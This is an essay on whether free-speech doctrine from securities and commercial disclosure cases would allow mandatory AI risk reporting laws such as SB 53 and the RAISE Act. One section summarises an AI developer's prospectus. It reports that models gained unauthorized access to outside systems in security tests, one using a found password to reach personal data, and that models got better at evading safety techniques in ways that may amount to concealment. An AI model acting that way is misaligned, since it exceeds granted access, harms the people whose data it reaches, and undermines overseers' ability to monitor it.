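# Securities Disclosure Litigation as Precedent for AI Risk Reporting Mandates

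## Securities disclosure and the free speech tests

United States securities law requires companies that sell shares or bonds to the public to publish detailed information about themselves, including information that may put buyers off. Since the early 2010s, companies and trade groups have challenged some of these duties in court under the First Amendment's protection of free speech. Their lawsuits raise the question of whether the government may make a company describe its own dangers in public, which also matters outside finance.

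Legislators are now writing such disclosure duties for artificial intelligence. California's SB 53 requires frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable AI models, to publish safety frameworks and disclose how they assess and reduce risks, and New York's RAISE Act imposes similar requirements (Sokhansanj and Arnold, 2026, *First Amendment Questions for AI Transparency Laws*). A judge who hears a challenge to such a law will look for precedents, and some of the closest involve companies that had to report on their minerals, share buybacks or exposure to climate change.

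### How securities disclosure works

Congress built the system after the stock market crash of 1929. The Securities Act of 1933 requires a company selling new securities to the public to file a registration statement describing its business, finances, management and main risks. The company must also give investors the central part of that document, the prospectus. The Securities Exchange Act of 1934 created the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the federal agency that writes and enforces the disclosure rules. It also requires companies with publicly traded shares to keep reporting through annual reports, quarterly reports and prompt notices of major events. The SEC does not judge whether an investment is good, so a company may sell shares in a venture that is likely to fail if it describes the venture honestly.

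Much of the system depends on materiality. A fact is material if it is substantially likely to matter to a reasonable investor who is deciding whether to buy, sell or vote. The Supreme Court adopted that standard for shareholder votes in TSC Industries v. Northway (1976) and extended it to trading in Basic v. Levinson (1988). For events that may never happen, courts applying Basic weigh the probability against the size of the consequences, so a merger that would transform a company can be material while it is still unlikely. Because the standard concerns investors' decisions, a danger that falls entirely on third parties and never threatens the company's value may not be material, however grave it is. A company must disclose a material fact only when a rule calls for it or when omitting it would make something else the company has said misleading.

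Under the 1933 Act, buyers can sue a company over a material falsehood or misleading omission in its registration statement without proving that anyone meant to deceive them. Investors suing over statements connected with trading more generally usually rely on Rule 10b-5, an SEC regulation, and must prove intent or recklessness. The SEC can also bring its own cases. A company that has to describe its risks in a securities filing must therefore consider both how the description will affect its reputation and whether a plaintiff will later call it false.

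### Why a duty to publish raises a free speech question

The Supreme Court has long applied the First Amendment not only to censorship but also to compelled speech, meaning words the government requires a person or company to say or publish. In West Virginia v. Barnette (1943), the Court stopped a state from forcing schoolchildren to salute the flag. In Miami Herald v. Tornillo (1974), it struck down a Florida law that made newspapers print replies from candidates they had criticized. Companies also have speech rights, and a company loses some control over what it publishes when it must add a message.

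If a law regulates conduct and burdens speech only incidentally, a court may skip this scrutiny and ask only whether the law is a rational way to address the problem. The Congressional Research Service cautions that speech and conduct are hard to separate and that the Supreme Court has not often used this doctrine to uphold a law. The doctrine is an awkward fit for a statute whose whole purpose is to require a published report. Some lawyers argue that securities regulation as a whole falls outside the ordinary tests, but the recent challenges have mostly depended on which of three tests applies.

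### The three tests

Strict scrutiny is the hardest test for the government to pass. It is the default for laws that regulate speech because of its content, including laws that compel particular statements. The government must show that the law is narrowly tailored to a compelling interest, and few laws survive.

Commercial speech, roughly speech tied to a commercial transaction, receives less protection. In 1973, during a fuel shortage, New York's utility regulator ordered electric companies to stop all advertising that promoted the use of electricity, and it kept the ban after the shortage eased. The U.S. Supreme Court struck down the ban in *Central Hudson Gas & Electric Corporation v. Public Service Commission* (1980) and set out the test that lawyers call intermediate scrutiny. A court first checks that the speech concerns lawful activity and does not mislead, because the government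 may ban commercial speech that fails either condition. The government must then show that it has a substantial interest, that its rule directly advances that interest, and that the rule is no more extensive than necessary. New York had a substantial interest in saving energy, but its ban was more extensive than necessary because it also covered advertising for equipment that would not have raised total energy use.

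The Court also gave two reasons why the government may regulate the content of commercial speech. Sellers know their products and markets, so they can judge whether a statement is accurate, and the profit motive makes them hard to deter from speaking. The first reason applies much better to quantities a company can measure than to forecasts.

Five years after *Central Hudson*, which concerned a ban, the U.S. Supreme Court considered a duty to disclose in *Zauderer v. Office of Disciplinary Counsel of the Supreme Court of Ohio* (1985). Philip Zauderer, an Ohio lawyer, advertised for women who had suffered injuries from the Dalkon Shield, a contraceptive device. He told readers that clients who recovered nothing would owe no legal fees, but not that they might still owe court costs. Ohio reprimanded him, in part for that omission. The justices threw out the parts of the reprimand that punished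 him for using a drawing and offering legal advice, but upheld the part about costs. They reasoned that Ohio had only required him to include "purely factual and uncontroversial information" about the terms of his services, without stopping him from saying anything, and that his constitutional interest in withholding such facts was "minimal".

A disclosure duty of that sort is valid if it is reasonably related to the state's interest in preventing deception and is not unjustified or unduly burdensome. Ohio did not have to survey readers to prove they were confused, choose the least restrictive method, or address the whole problem at once. Justices William Brennan and Thurgood Marshall thought the majority exaggerated the difference between compelling speech and suppressing it. They would have required proof that a disclosure directly served a substantial interest, and companies still make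 much the same argument.

Whether a disclosure rule survives can depend on which test the court applies. Suppose a city orders chain restaurants to print the calories in each dish on the menu. Under strict scrutiny, the rule probably fails because a judge can easily think of less intrusive methods, such as publishing the figures itself or paying restaurants to join a voluntary scheme. Under intermediate scrutiny, public health is a substantial interest, so the argument turns to evidence about whether diners who see the number order differently and whether the rule covers more dishes than it needs to. With good data, the city might win. Under Zauderer review, the rule survives because the number is a fact about the restaurant's own food and costs little to print. The Second Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers New York, upheld New York City's calorie rule on this basis in 2009.

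Now suppose the restaurant must rate each dish as healthy or unhealthy. The case for lenient review weakens, because the restaurant must judge its own food and the rating is not plainly a fact. Duties of self-characterization, which make a company judge or label its own conduct, product or risk, have caused much of the trouble in the securities cases. A law that requires an AI developer to assess its own risks comes close to imposing such a duty.

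### NIFLA and the word "uncontroversial"

Sokhansanj and Arnold write that, until fairly recently, courts usually applied the lenient Zauderer test to factual disclosure rules for businesses. A dispute over a California law made that less certain. The law targeted "crisis pregnancy centers", which try to dissuade women from having abortions. It required licensed clinics that mainly served pregnant women to give clients a notice that the state offered free or low-cost family planning, prenatal care and abortion, with a telephone number. Unlicensed centers had to state, on site and in all their advertising, that they had no medical license.

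In *National Institute of Family and Life Advocates v. Becerra* (2018), five of the nine U.S. Supreme Court justices held that both of California's required notices likely violated the First Amendment. They refused to apply Zauderer to the licensed clinics' notice because it described the state's services, not the clinics' own, and because its subject included abortion, a controversial topic. That notice then failed even intermediate scrutiny, because the law did not cover most of California's nearly 1,000 community clinics and because the state could have advertised its programs itself. The unlicensed centers' notice failed even on the assumption that Zauderer applied. California had not shown that the notice would remedy a real harm, and it had dictated the exact wording, in as many as 13 languages in some counties, regardless of what the centers said in their own advertisements.

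The NIFLA majority could perhaps have relied only on the fact that the licensed clinics were advertising somebody else's services. It also relied on the topic of the disclosure, which made "uncontroversial" a requirement separate from factual accuracy. Stenz (2019), in *The Demise of Zauderer*, observes that other courts had looked only at whether the information was true, whereas the NIFLA majority allowed an indisputably factual disclosure to fall outside the lenient test. Lower courts have disagreed about the meaning of "uncontroversial" since 1985, according to Fowler in *The "Uncontroversial" Controversy in Compelled Commercial Disclosures*.

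The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and eight other western states, has defined controversy both narrowly and broadly. In 2019 it upheld a city ordinance that made retailers warn customers about radiation from phones carried in a pocket, because the warning did not force retailers to take sides in a heated political controversy. Sokhansanj and Arnold contrast that decision with rulings against mandatory cancer warnings for acrylamide, a chemical that forms in some cooked foods, and glyphosate, a weedkiller. In those cases, the judges held that scientific debate over the risk was enough to make the warnings controversial. Under the broader definition, almost any compelled statement about the danger of a new technology could be challenged, since experts seldom agree about such dangers early on.

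Defenders of disclosure laws rely on the NIFLA majority's statement that it did not question health and safety warnings "long considered permissible", or purely factual and uncontroversial disclosures about commercial products. That helps a cigarette label more than a new kind of report, which has no long history. The Court used the same terms in Chiles v. Salazar (2026), which FindLaw reproduces, when it distinguished Colorado's limits on what counselors may say from informed-consent laws, which usually require only factual and uncontroversial disclosure.

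### Two open disputes

Courts disagree about where commercial speech ends. Central Hudson defines it both as expression that relates solely to the economic interests of the speaker and its audience and, more narrowly, as speech that proposes a commercial transaction. An advertisement meets both definitions. A safety report on a company's website proposes no sale, though customers and investors may read it before they spend money. In the same 1980 case, the Supreme Court declined to give full protection to every advertisement that touches a public debate, because so many products are connected to the environment, energy or health. The Ninth Circuit has been more willing to treat a contested subject as a reason for stricter review. In 2024 it applied strict scrutiny and blocked a California law that made social media companies report on how they handled hate speech, misinformation and similar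 material. According to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Ninth Circuit Leaves Core California Emissions Disclosures in Place* (2026), the same court on November 9, 2026 treated reports of a company's own greenhouse gas emissions as commercial speech, but not its assessments of the risks climate change poses to its business.

Courts also disagree about whether Zauderer review applies to disclosures that serve purposes other than preventing deception. The 1985 holding mentions only deception, and Zauderer's advertisement was misleading because of what it left out. Courts have since used the lenient test for disclosures with other aims, such as warnings about sugar and labels that show where meat comes from. Some judges and many challengers argue that the Supreme Court has applied the test only to misleading commercial speech. Sokhansanj and Arnold call this narrow reading a minority position,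 but the NIFLA majority did not rule it out, because it left open which state interests are enough.

The Ninth Circuit upheld a California requirement that day care centers tell parents about a child's right to attend religious activities of the parents' choice. According to Catholic World Report, the court found the notice factual, uncontroversial, and reasonably related to protecting children, an interest other than preventing deception. The State of West Virginia (2026) and ten other states urged the Supreme Court to take the case and clarify Zauderer. *Certiorari Denied In Christian Day Care's Challenge to California's Licensing Requirements* (2026), published by Religion Clause, reports that the Court declined on May 18, 2026. The denial left the matter unsettled because a refusal to hear a case sets no precedent.

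The scope of Zauderer matters a great deal for AI laws, because a statute that requires a developer to describe catastrophic risks usually does not correct a misleading advertisement. If Zauderer covers only deception, such a statute faces intermediate scrutiny at best, and strict scrutiny if the court also decides that the report is not commercial speech.

### Early rulings and their reach

Many of the recent decisions are provisional, because a company that challenges a law often asks at once for a preliminary injunction, which blocks the law while the case continues. The judge weighs four factors the Supreme Court listed in Winter v. Natural Resources Defense Council (2008): whether the challenger is likely to win, whether it is likely to suffer irreparable harm without the injunction, how the hardships on each side compare, and where the public interest lies. In speech cases, a challenger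 that is likely to win usually gets the injunction, because courts treat even a brief loss of First Amendment freedom as irreparable harm.

The resulting opinion may discuss the Constitution at length and still be a prediction based on limited evidence. NIFLA was such a case, and the majority noted that California might yet gather enough evidence to justify the unlicensed notice. Morrison Foerster stresses that the November 2026 climate ruling is not final and that both sides can still prove their case in the trial court. Similarly, a judge who denies an injunction has not ruled that the law is valid.

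A published decision of a federal appeals court binds the federal trial courts in its circuit, the group of states it covers, and later three-judge panels of the same court, until the Supreme Court or a larger panel of that court overrules it. Courts elsewhere may find it persuasive but don't have to follow it. The Ninth Circuit's legal rulings in a climate case therefore constrain a federal judge who hears a challenge to California's SB 53, while a federal judge in New York hearing a challenge to the RAISE Act follows the Second Circuit and may reach a different result.

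A single appeals court can strike down an SEC rule for the whole country. Challengers can generally file in the circuit where they have their main place of business or in Washington, D.C. This helps explain why business groups have taken several of their cases to the Fifth Circuit, which covers Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi.

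## Risk factors that companies write about themselves

Securities filings require companies to describe their main risks, and therefore to characterize themselves. Companies have complied for decades and almost never raised constitutional objections, so the duty appears safe from challenge. AI developers that sell shares already describe the dangers of their models under this duty.

### Three duties in Regulation S-K

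Regulation S-K is the SEC's rulebook for the prose sections of a filing. It has governed registration statements and periodic reports since the early 1980s, according to Securities Law Blog's *SEC Opens Public Comment On Regulation S-K*. Three of its items require a company to write about its own risks.

Item 105 requires a company to discuss, under the heading "Risk Factors", the material factors that make an investment in it speculative or risky. The company must give each risk its own subheading and explain concisely how it affects the business or the securities. The SEC discourages companies from listing risks that could apply to any company, and those that do must put them at the end under a separate caption. If the section is longer than 15 pages, the company must add a summary of no more than two pages. Risk factors appeared mainly in prospectuses until 2005, when the SEC extended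 the requirement to annual reports.

Item 303 governs management's discussion and analysis, the part of a filing in which executives explain the company's results. Its forward-looking part covers known trends and uncertainties that are reasonably likely to have a material effect on revenue, income or access to cash. Suppose a company's largest customer has threatened to leave. If managers conclude that the departure is not reasonably likely, they don't have to disclose the threat under this item. Otherwise, they must assume the customer will leave and disclose the threat, unless they conclude that the loss is not reasonably likely to have a material effect.

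Item 106, which the SEC added in 2023, requires a company to describe its processes for assessing, identifying and managing material cybersecurity risks, its board's oversight of those risks, and the expertise of the managers in charge. The company must also disclose whether cybersecurity threats, including past incidents, have materially affected it or are reasonably likely to. It does not have to have good processes, or any at all. Item 106 is the closest of the three duties to the new AI statutes, which also require companies to describe their methods.

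Under all three items, the company and its lawyers choose the words. SEC staff can send comments and press for clearer language, but they do not endorse the result. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the filing for the AI developer's first public share offering, carries a notice on its cover that no regulator has "passed upon the accuracy or adequacy of this prospectus". SEC rules dictate the substance of that notice, but this required language describes what the SEC has done, not the company's opinion of itself.

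### Forecasts, half-truths and silence

In 1995, Congress worried that fear of lawsuits was discouraging companies from publishing forecasts, so it created a safe harbor for forward-looking statements in the Private Securities Litigation Reform Act. A company can defeat an investor's claim if it identified the statement as forward-looking and accompanied it with meaningful cautions naming important factors that could produce a different result. It can also win if the investor fails to prove that the speaker actually knew the statement was false.

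The safe harbor does not protect statements about the past or present, and it gives no defense when the SEC sues. Congress also excluded initial public offerings, so a company selling shares to the public for the first time must rely on a similar but less certain doctrine that judges developed.

Risk factors often supply the warnings that the safe harbor requires, so a long list of dangers protects the company. But a warning can still mislead if it describes something that has already happened as a mere possibility. In 2023 the Ninth Circuit let investors sue Facebook over risk factors warning that misuse of user data could harm the company, although the political consultancy Cambridge Analytica had already misused such data. The Supreme Court agreed to hear Facebook's appeal, then dismissed it in November 2024 without deciding the case.

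The Supreme Court addressed a different problem, silence, in Macquarie Infrastructure v. Moab Partners (2024). A Macquarie subsidiary rented out storage for liquids, including a high-sulfur fuel oil. In 2016 an international body adopted a limit on sulfur in shipping fuel, to take effect in 2020. Macquarie did not discuss the limit in its filings. When it announced in 2018 that customers were renting less storage, partly because the market for that oil had shrunk, its share price fell about 41 percent. Moab, an investor, argued that Item 303 had required Macquarie to disclose the threat and that its silence was therefore fraud.

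The justices unanimously disagreed. Rule 10b-5(b), the part of the antifraud rule at issue, forbids false statements and half-truths, so an investor suing under it over an omission must identify a company statement that the omission made misleading. In the Court's example, a child who ate a whole cake tells a half-truth by admitting only to having had dessert, but not by saying nothing at all.

The decision left Item 303 in place. The SEC can still enforce it, and buyers can still sue under the Securities Act of 1933 when a registration statement omits a material fact that a rule requires. A company going public therefore faces the greatest legal risk for saying too little, and it also lacks the statutory protection for forecasts.

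### An AI developer's risk factors

Anthropic filed its registration statement on October 26, 2026. On November 18, it priced 980 million shares at $83 each, an offering of about $81 billion (Anthropic, 2026). The risk factors take up about 94 of the filing's roughly 300 pages (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*). They run to 69,800 words, compared with 15,600 in the filing with which Meta went public (Mills, 2026, *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks*).

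Much of this concerns ordinary business, such as competition and computing contracts. The passages about the models mix reported facts with forecasts and judgments, often within one sentence. The table below separates these elements in five of the passages, using the text published by ABC News' *Anthropic's SEC filing devotes 90 pages to risk* (2026), Nolan and Mills.

| Subject | Fact | Forecast | Judgment |
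|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe | People inside and outside the company have raised concerns | Advanced AI could endanger humanity | Which safeguards would be "appropriate" |
| Weapons | The most capable models have shown relevant capabilities | Future models will probably show them too | The help to an attacker would be "meaningful" |
| Safeguards | People have circumvented them | People may do so again | The safeguards are "incomplete" |
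| Measuring alignment | Models have become better at getting around some safety techniques | The company's ability to measure alignment may decline | Some of the behavior amounts to concealment |
| Security tests | Four models gained unauthorized access to outside systems | None | The evidence does not show models pursuing goals of their own |

The passage on safeguards shows the influence of cases like Facebook's. Anthropic wrote that its safeguards "have been and may in the future again be circumvented", which admits past failures as well as future risk and makes it harder to claim that the company hid those failures. It also described what had happened in the security tests. In one, a model used a password it had found to gain administrator access, collected more credentials, changed settings and reached an individual's personal information.

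The sentence on catastrophe is more guarded. In it, Anthropic states only that others, and some people within the company, have raised concerns, which is true whatever its management believes. It gives no estimate of the likelihood, although chief executive Dario Amodei has publicly put the chance that AI destroys humanity at between 10 and 25 percent, as Nolan noted. Item 105 does not require an estimate, and it lets a company disclose a danger by reporting a debate about it without taking a position.

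Mills called Anthropic's S-1 an unusually candid warning, but the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz thought it played the danger down. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026), he objected that the filing mentions existential risk only briefly and in the passive voice, and treats alignment problems as mostly prosaic. Both readings are plausible. The filing is highly unusual compared with other prospectuses, but someone who wanted to know how dangerous Anthropic considers its models would get little more than a list of possibilities.

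Companies write risk factors for investors, which partly explains what they cover. ABC News quoted Anthropic's description of the section as covering scenarios that could harm its reputation, business, financial condition and results. The section includes harm to the public because it could lead to lawsuits, lost customers or regulation that would harm the company. Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors*, complained that the filing contains little about risks to everyone else and proposed a second prospectus addressed to the public. AI transparency statutes attempt something similar. Like the proposed second prospectus, they lack the connection to a sale of shares that makes the investor prospectus easy to defend.

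Those statutes now appear in risk factors. When SpaceX filed to go public in May 2026, it warned investors about regulatory exposure at its AI subsidiary xAI, citing California's Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) and New York's RAISE Act among the sources, according to MLex (2026).

### How much the warnings tell investors

The Conference Board, a business research group, found in October 2025 that 72 percent of S&P 500 companies disclosed at least one material AI risk, up from 12 percent in 2023. Damage to reputation was the most common concern, disclosed by 38 percent of companies. *Are Companies Taking AI Risks Seriously?* (Uberti-Bona Marin et al., 2025) examined a wider sample of more than 30,000 annual reports from over 7,000 companies and found that the share mentioning AI risk rose from 4 percent in 2020 to over 43 percent in 2024. Many of the passages were generic or gave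 no detail on how the company was reducing the risk.

Complaints about boilerplate are much older than AI. Dyer, Lang and Stice-Lawrence (2017) found that the median annual report grew from about 23,000 words in 1996 to almost 50,000 in 2013, and that risk factors were one of three topics that accounted for nearly all of the growth. A company has good reason to add a warning and little reason to remove one, because a plaintiff may later cite the omission.

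Long risk factor sections can still be useful to investors. Campbell and colleagues (2014) studied reports from the first years after the SEC extended the duty to disclose risk factors. They found that companies facing greater risk wrote more about it, and that investors adjusted their assessments of a company's riskiness in response to what they read. Hope, Hu and Lu (2016) measured how specific the sections were by counting names, places, dates and amounts relative to total words, and found that the stock market reacted more strongly to more specific sections.

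Investors also miss much of the information in company filings. In *Lazy Prices* (2020), Cohen, Malloy and Nguyen compared each company's filings with its own earlier ones between 1995 and 2014. Buying companies that kept their wording and betting against those that changed it earned up to 1.88 percent a month more than standard models predict, and changes to risk factors were among the most informative. Prices barely moved when the altered filings appeared, apparently because most readers did not compare them with the previous year's.

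These findings suggest that a duty to describe risk works better when it elicits specific details and when readers can track changes over time. The studies measured prices and analysts' forecasts, so they do not show whether descriptions of AI hazards help the public. A state defending an AI statute under intermediate scrutiny would need separate evidence on that point.

The SEC has responded to the complaints about length by moving to reduce disclosure requirements. In January 2026 it announced a plan to reform Regulation S-K so that companies disclose material information without what it called "an avalanche of immaterial information", according to Taft's *SEC Releases Statement on Reforming Regulation S-K Disclosure Requirements* (2026). JD Supra's *SEC Proposes Comprehensive Reform Of Regulation S-K* describes a request for comments, due on April 13, rather than the draft rule its title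 suggests. In February, SEC chairman Paul Atkins argued for a "minimum effective dose" of regulation grounded in financial materiality, according to Jones Day's *SEC Outlines 2026 Disclosure Reform Priorities* (2026). Commissioner Mark Uyeda has suggested simplifying Item 106, as Mondaq's *SEC Soliciting Comments on Potential Deregulation of Public Company Disclosures* reports.

The SEC then made formal proposals on other subjects. Baker McKenzie's *SEC proposes significant public offering reforms* (2026) reports that on May 19, 2026, the agency proposed to extend to most public companies the lighter disclosure rules that now apply to smaller ones. Smaller companies may currently omit risk factors from their annual reports, so many more companies could drop the section if the final rule extends that exemption. In June the SEC proposed to withdraw its climate rules (*Rescission of Climate-Related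 Disclosure Rules*, 2026). In November it proposed to reduce what companies disclose about executive pay (Law360, *SEC Finally Issues Proposal To Limit Exec Pay Disclosures*). By the end of November, the review had not produced a final amendment to Items 105, 303 or 106.

### Why nobody has overturned these duties

No First Amendment challenge to any of the three items appears to have succeeded, but companies have hardly tried. The record is therefore weaker evidence that courts would uphold the items than it seems.

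Companies have practical reasons not to challenge Item 105 in court. Risk factors help protect them from investors' lawsuits, so they would lose a defense if a court struck down the rule. A company going public also needs the SEC to let its registration statement take effect, and few would delay a sale of shares to litigate over a section their lawyers want to include anyway.

Item 105, which requires companies to disclose risk factors, also has legal advantages under the First Amendment. A prospectus offers something for sale, so it is commercial speech under even the narrowest definition. Its statements concern the company's own business, unlike the notice about state services in NIFLA. The company also reaches its own conclusion about each danger, and can call it remote or omit it as immaterial. The lenient Zauderer standard still fits poorly, because a warning about human extinction is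 neither purely factual nor uncontroversial. A court that took those words literally might apply intermediate scrutiny to Item 105. The government would then rely on its interest in informed investors. That position is stronger than California's was in defending SB 261, its climate risk law, which applies to companies whether or not they sell shares to the public.

### The claimed securities exception

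The argument that securities regulation is entirely exempt from the usual tests rests mainly on four decisions, none of which involved a company objecting to describing its own risks.

In Ohralik v. Ohio State Bar Association (1978), the Supreme Court upheld the punishment of a lawyer who had sought clients in person among accident victims. The Court listed examples of communications that the government may regulate without offending the First Amendment, including "the exchange of information about securities" and corporate proxy statements, which shareholders receive before a vote. Nobody in the case had argued about securities, so the remark was dictum, a comment unnecessary to the result. The Court also did not distinguish between punishing false statements and compelling new ones.

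Lowe v. SEC (1985) raised the question of whether the First Amendment protects speech about securities. Christopher Lowe published investment newsletters. After he was convicted of crimes, the SEC revoked his firm's registration as an investment adviser and tried to stop the newsletters. Five justices ruled for Lowe by reading the statute to exclude genuine publishers, which let them avoid the constitutional question. The other three who took part thought that the statute did cover him but that banning the newsletters violated the First Amendment, which implies that speech about securities has some protection.

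The best authority for a special rule for securities speech comes from the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court that hears many challenges to federal agencies. In SEC v. Wall Street Publishing Institute (1988), the SEC claimed that companies had rewarded a magazine for flattering articles about them. A federal statute requires anyone paid to publicize a security to disclose the payment. The court held that the government could impose that duty because its power over speech about securities is at least as broad as its power over commercial speech. But the magazine would only have had to disclose a simple fact about a payment, which corrected a false impression of independence, so the duty would probably have survived Zauderer review too.

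In Full Value Advisors v. SEC (2011), an investment manager objected to a law that requires managers with more than $100 million in certain securities to report their holdings every quarter. Full Value considered its list of holdings a trade secret and the requirement compelled speech. The D.C. Circuit rejected the speech claim and said that First Amendment principles apply differently to securities regulation. It also stressed that the SEC was the only audience for the filing at that stage, because the manager could ask the agency to keep the information confidential. A company that reports privately to a regulator doesn't have to speak to the public in its own name, so the case supports confidential reporting requirements in an AI law more than it supports publication requirements.

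Scholars disagree about whether these fragments amount to an exception. Frederick Schauer, in *The Boundaries of the First Amendment* (2004), used securities disclosure as a leading example of speech that courts leave outside the amendment's coverage, even though the SEC regulates it based on content every day. His largely descriptive argument was that politics, history and institutions explain the boundary better than any theory of free speech. Michael Siebecker (2006) defended special treatment more directly. He warned that companies could add political statements to their disclosures to gain stronger protection, and that ordinary scrutiny would then undermine a system investors depend on.

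Nicholas Wolfson, an early critic, argued in *The First Amendment and the SEC* (1988) that statements about companies and their prospects deserve full protection because they are hard to separate from other speech about economic and public affairs. Henry Butler and Larry Ribstein (1994) made a similar argument for speech about corporate governance. The critics have the stronger argument about precedent, since the Supreme Court has never held that the exception exists. But Schauer's description still fits how courts behave, and judges would hesitate to adopt a theory that cast doubt on the regulation of every prospectus.

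Even defenders of the exception would have trouble extending it to an AI safety statute, because their reasons for it concern markets and investors. If the same sentence about a model's ability to conceal its objectives appeared in a prospectus and in a safety report published under state law, the exception could cover only the sentence in the prospectus. Its reach is doubtful even for the SEC's own rules. In 2014 the D.C. Circuit declined to apply it to a disclosure rule about minerals from Central Africa, although Congress had put that disclosure requirement in the Securities Exchange Act.

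## The conflict minerals label: NAM v. SEC

That rule grew out of the fighting in the eastern Democratic Republic of the Congo (DRC), where armed groups raised money by extorting miners and sometimes by running mines themselves. Congress responded in July 2010 with section 1502 of the Dodd-Frank financial reform act, which required the SEC to make companies investigate and disclose the origin of four "conflict minerals": gold, tantalum, tin and tungsten. Companies could keep buying from mines that financed the fighting but would have to tell the public. Congress hoped the publicity would push them toward other sources and cut the armed groups' income.

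The SEC adopted its conflict minerals rule in August 2012 by a vote of 3 to 2. The D.C. Circuit's *National Association of Manufacturers v. Securities and Exchange Commission* (2015) notes that the agency admitted the intended benefits were "quite different from the economic or investor protection benefits" it usually pursued. The case therefore tested whether Congress could use securities disclosure for a purpose that had little to do with investors.

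### From the supply chain to the label

The rule had three steps. A publicly traded phone maker that files reports with the SEC, for example, might sell phones with tantalum in the capacitors, tin in the solder, gold in the circuits and a little tungsten in the vibration motor.

The company first had to work out whether the rule covered it. The rule applied if any of the four minerals was necessary to the phone's function or production. It had no exemption for tiny amounts, and it applied even if the company hired a contractor to build the phones.

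It then had to make a "reasonable country of origin inquiry" into whether the minerals came from the DRC or a bordering country. In practice, a phone maker sends questionnaires to its suppliers and tries to trace the minerals to the smelters that processed them. If the company found no reason to believe the minerals came from the region, or reasonably believed they came from scrap, it only had to describe its inquiry briefly on a new form, Form SD.

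If a solder supplier instead named a smelter that bought Congolese tin ore, the company had to exercise due diligence, investigating more closely where the tin came from and who had handled it. Smelters are a natural place to check because relatively few process these minerals, and industry programs audit many of them. If the company still had reason to believe that the tin might come from the region, it had to write a conflict minerals report describing its investigation and what it had learned about the minerals' origin. It had to hire an independent auditor to review the report, attach the report to Form SD, and post it on its website.

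The disputed words belonged in this report. The statute defined a product as "DRC conflict free" if it contained no minerals that "directly or indirectly finance or benefit armed groups" in the region. If the phone maker learned that the smelter had passed an audit but that a trader further up the chain had lost the records for some of the ore, it could not conclude that its phones met the definition. It would have to list them as having "not been found to be 'DRC conflict free'", the same words used by a company that knew its tin had financed an armed group.

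The SEC allowed a transition period of two years, or four for smaller companies. During that time, a company that could not find out where its minerals came from, or whether they had benefited armed groups, could call its products "DRC conflict undeterminable" and skip the audit.

### The 2014 opinion

The National Association of Manufacturers (NAM) and other business groups challenged the rule and lost on every point in the trial court. A three-judge D.C. Circuit panel decided the appeal on April 14, 2014, in an opinion by Judge Raymond Randolph.

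The judges unanimously rejected NAM's objections under administrative law. Companies often use these minerals in very small quantities, so the SEC could reasonably refuse to exempt small amounts. It could also require due diligence from a company with reason to believe that its minerals "may have originated" in the region. Finally, it could cover companies that hire manufacturers and give smaller companies longer to adapt.

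NAM also argued that the SEC had never determined whether the rule would help the Congo. The judges replied that they could not see what the agency could have done better, because any benefit would occur on the other side of the world, in a conflict on which there was little reliable information. Congress had decided that disclosure would help, and the SEC had to write a rule.

NAM's free speech claim was much narrower. NAM challenged only the duty to describe products as not found to be conflict free, and its lawyer told the court that NAM had no First Amendment objection to the rest of the report. NAM won on this claim, with Judge David Sentelle joining Randolph.

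The SEC argued that the label conveyed plain facts and so should get only rational basis review, which the panel equated with the lenient Zauderer test. But in a 2012 case about graphic cigarette warnings, the D.C. Circuit had limited Zauderer to disclosures that prevent consumers from being deceived, and the SEC had conceded that the label did not serve that purpose. Amnesty International, which had joined the case to defend the rule, invoked the government's broad power to regulate securities. The majority answered that an exception for securities regulation would let Congress make companies disclose their directors' political ideologies.

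Randolph also doubted that the label was factual. "Products and minerals do not fight conflicts," he wrote, so "conflict free" was a metaphor for moral responsibility. He objected that the label forced a company to "confess blood on its hands" even if it condemned the war in the strongest terms and denied that it was partly to blame just because a supplier's supplier had paid off a militia.

The majority did not decide whether strict scrutiny or the intermediate Central Hudson test applied, because it found that the label failed even Central Hudson, the easier test to meet. NAM had suggested letting companies describe their products in their own words, or having the SEC use information from the companies to publish its own list of products linked to the war. The SEC said neither would work as well but offered no evidence. It also argued that the burden was slight because a company could explain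 what the label meant. The majority replied that anyone the government compels to speak can almost always add an explanation, which reduces the injury but does not remove it.

The government list was less practical than the majority assumed. The Dodd-Frank Act required the Commerce Department to list the facilities worldwide that process conflict minerals. In September 2014 the department published a list but admitted it could not tell which facilities handled minerals that financed the fighting. An SEC list based on companies' filings would have had the same gaps as the filings. Letting companies choose their own words was the better alternative, because readers would still learn what each company had found.

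### American Meat Institute and the rehearing

The third judge, Sri Srinivasan, thought the panel should not rule on the speech claim yet, because the full D.C. Circuit was about to decide which disclosures Zauderer covered. That case, American Meat Institute v. USDA, concerned a federal rule that made meat labels name the countries where the animal was born, raised and slaughtered. In July 2014 the full court upheld the rule. It held that Zauderer also covers disclosures with purposes other than preventing deception, and it accepted helping shoppers choose American products as one such purpose. It also held that under Zauderer, unlike under Central Hudson, the government does not have to prove that a disclosure will achieve its purpose.

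That decision overruled the panel's premise for refusing to apply Zauderer to conflict minerals. The panel granted the SEC and Amnesty's request for a rehearing. On August 18, 2015, Randolph and Sentelle struck down the label again, for new reasons.

### Three new grounds

Randolph now held that Zauderer applies only to advertising and to product labels at the point of sale, whereas the conflict minerals statement appeared in an annual report and on a website. He counted thirteen references to advertising in Zauderer's few pages on compelled disclosure. He also cited two later Supreme Court decisions. In Hurley (1995), about a Boston parade, the justices described Zauderer as a rule about commercial advertising and said that speakers may generally decline to state even facts. In United Foods (2001), about a mushroom producer required to help pay for generic advertisements, they distinguished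 Zauderer as a case about voluntary advertising. Because Zauderer did not apply, he concluded, the label failed for the reasons he had given in 2014.

This ground has the widest consequences because few corporate reports are advertisements. A court that followed it would apply at least intermediate scrutiny to an AI developer's published safety report, even if the report were purely factual.

The majority also gave an alternative ground in case American Meat did govern. It accepted that relieving the humanitarian crisis was a sufficient purpose but found no proof that the label would serve it. Randolph had to reconstruct the theory behind the law himself, which was that some companies would avoid the region to escape the cost of compliance, armed groups would lose revenue, and the violence would ease. The SEC estimated that cost at $3 billion to $4 billion at first and $207 million to $609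 million a year afterward.

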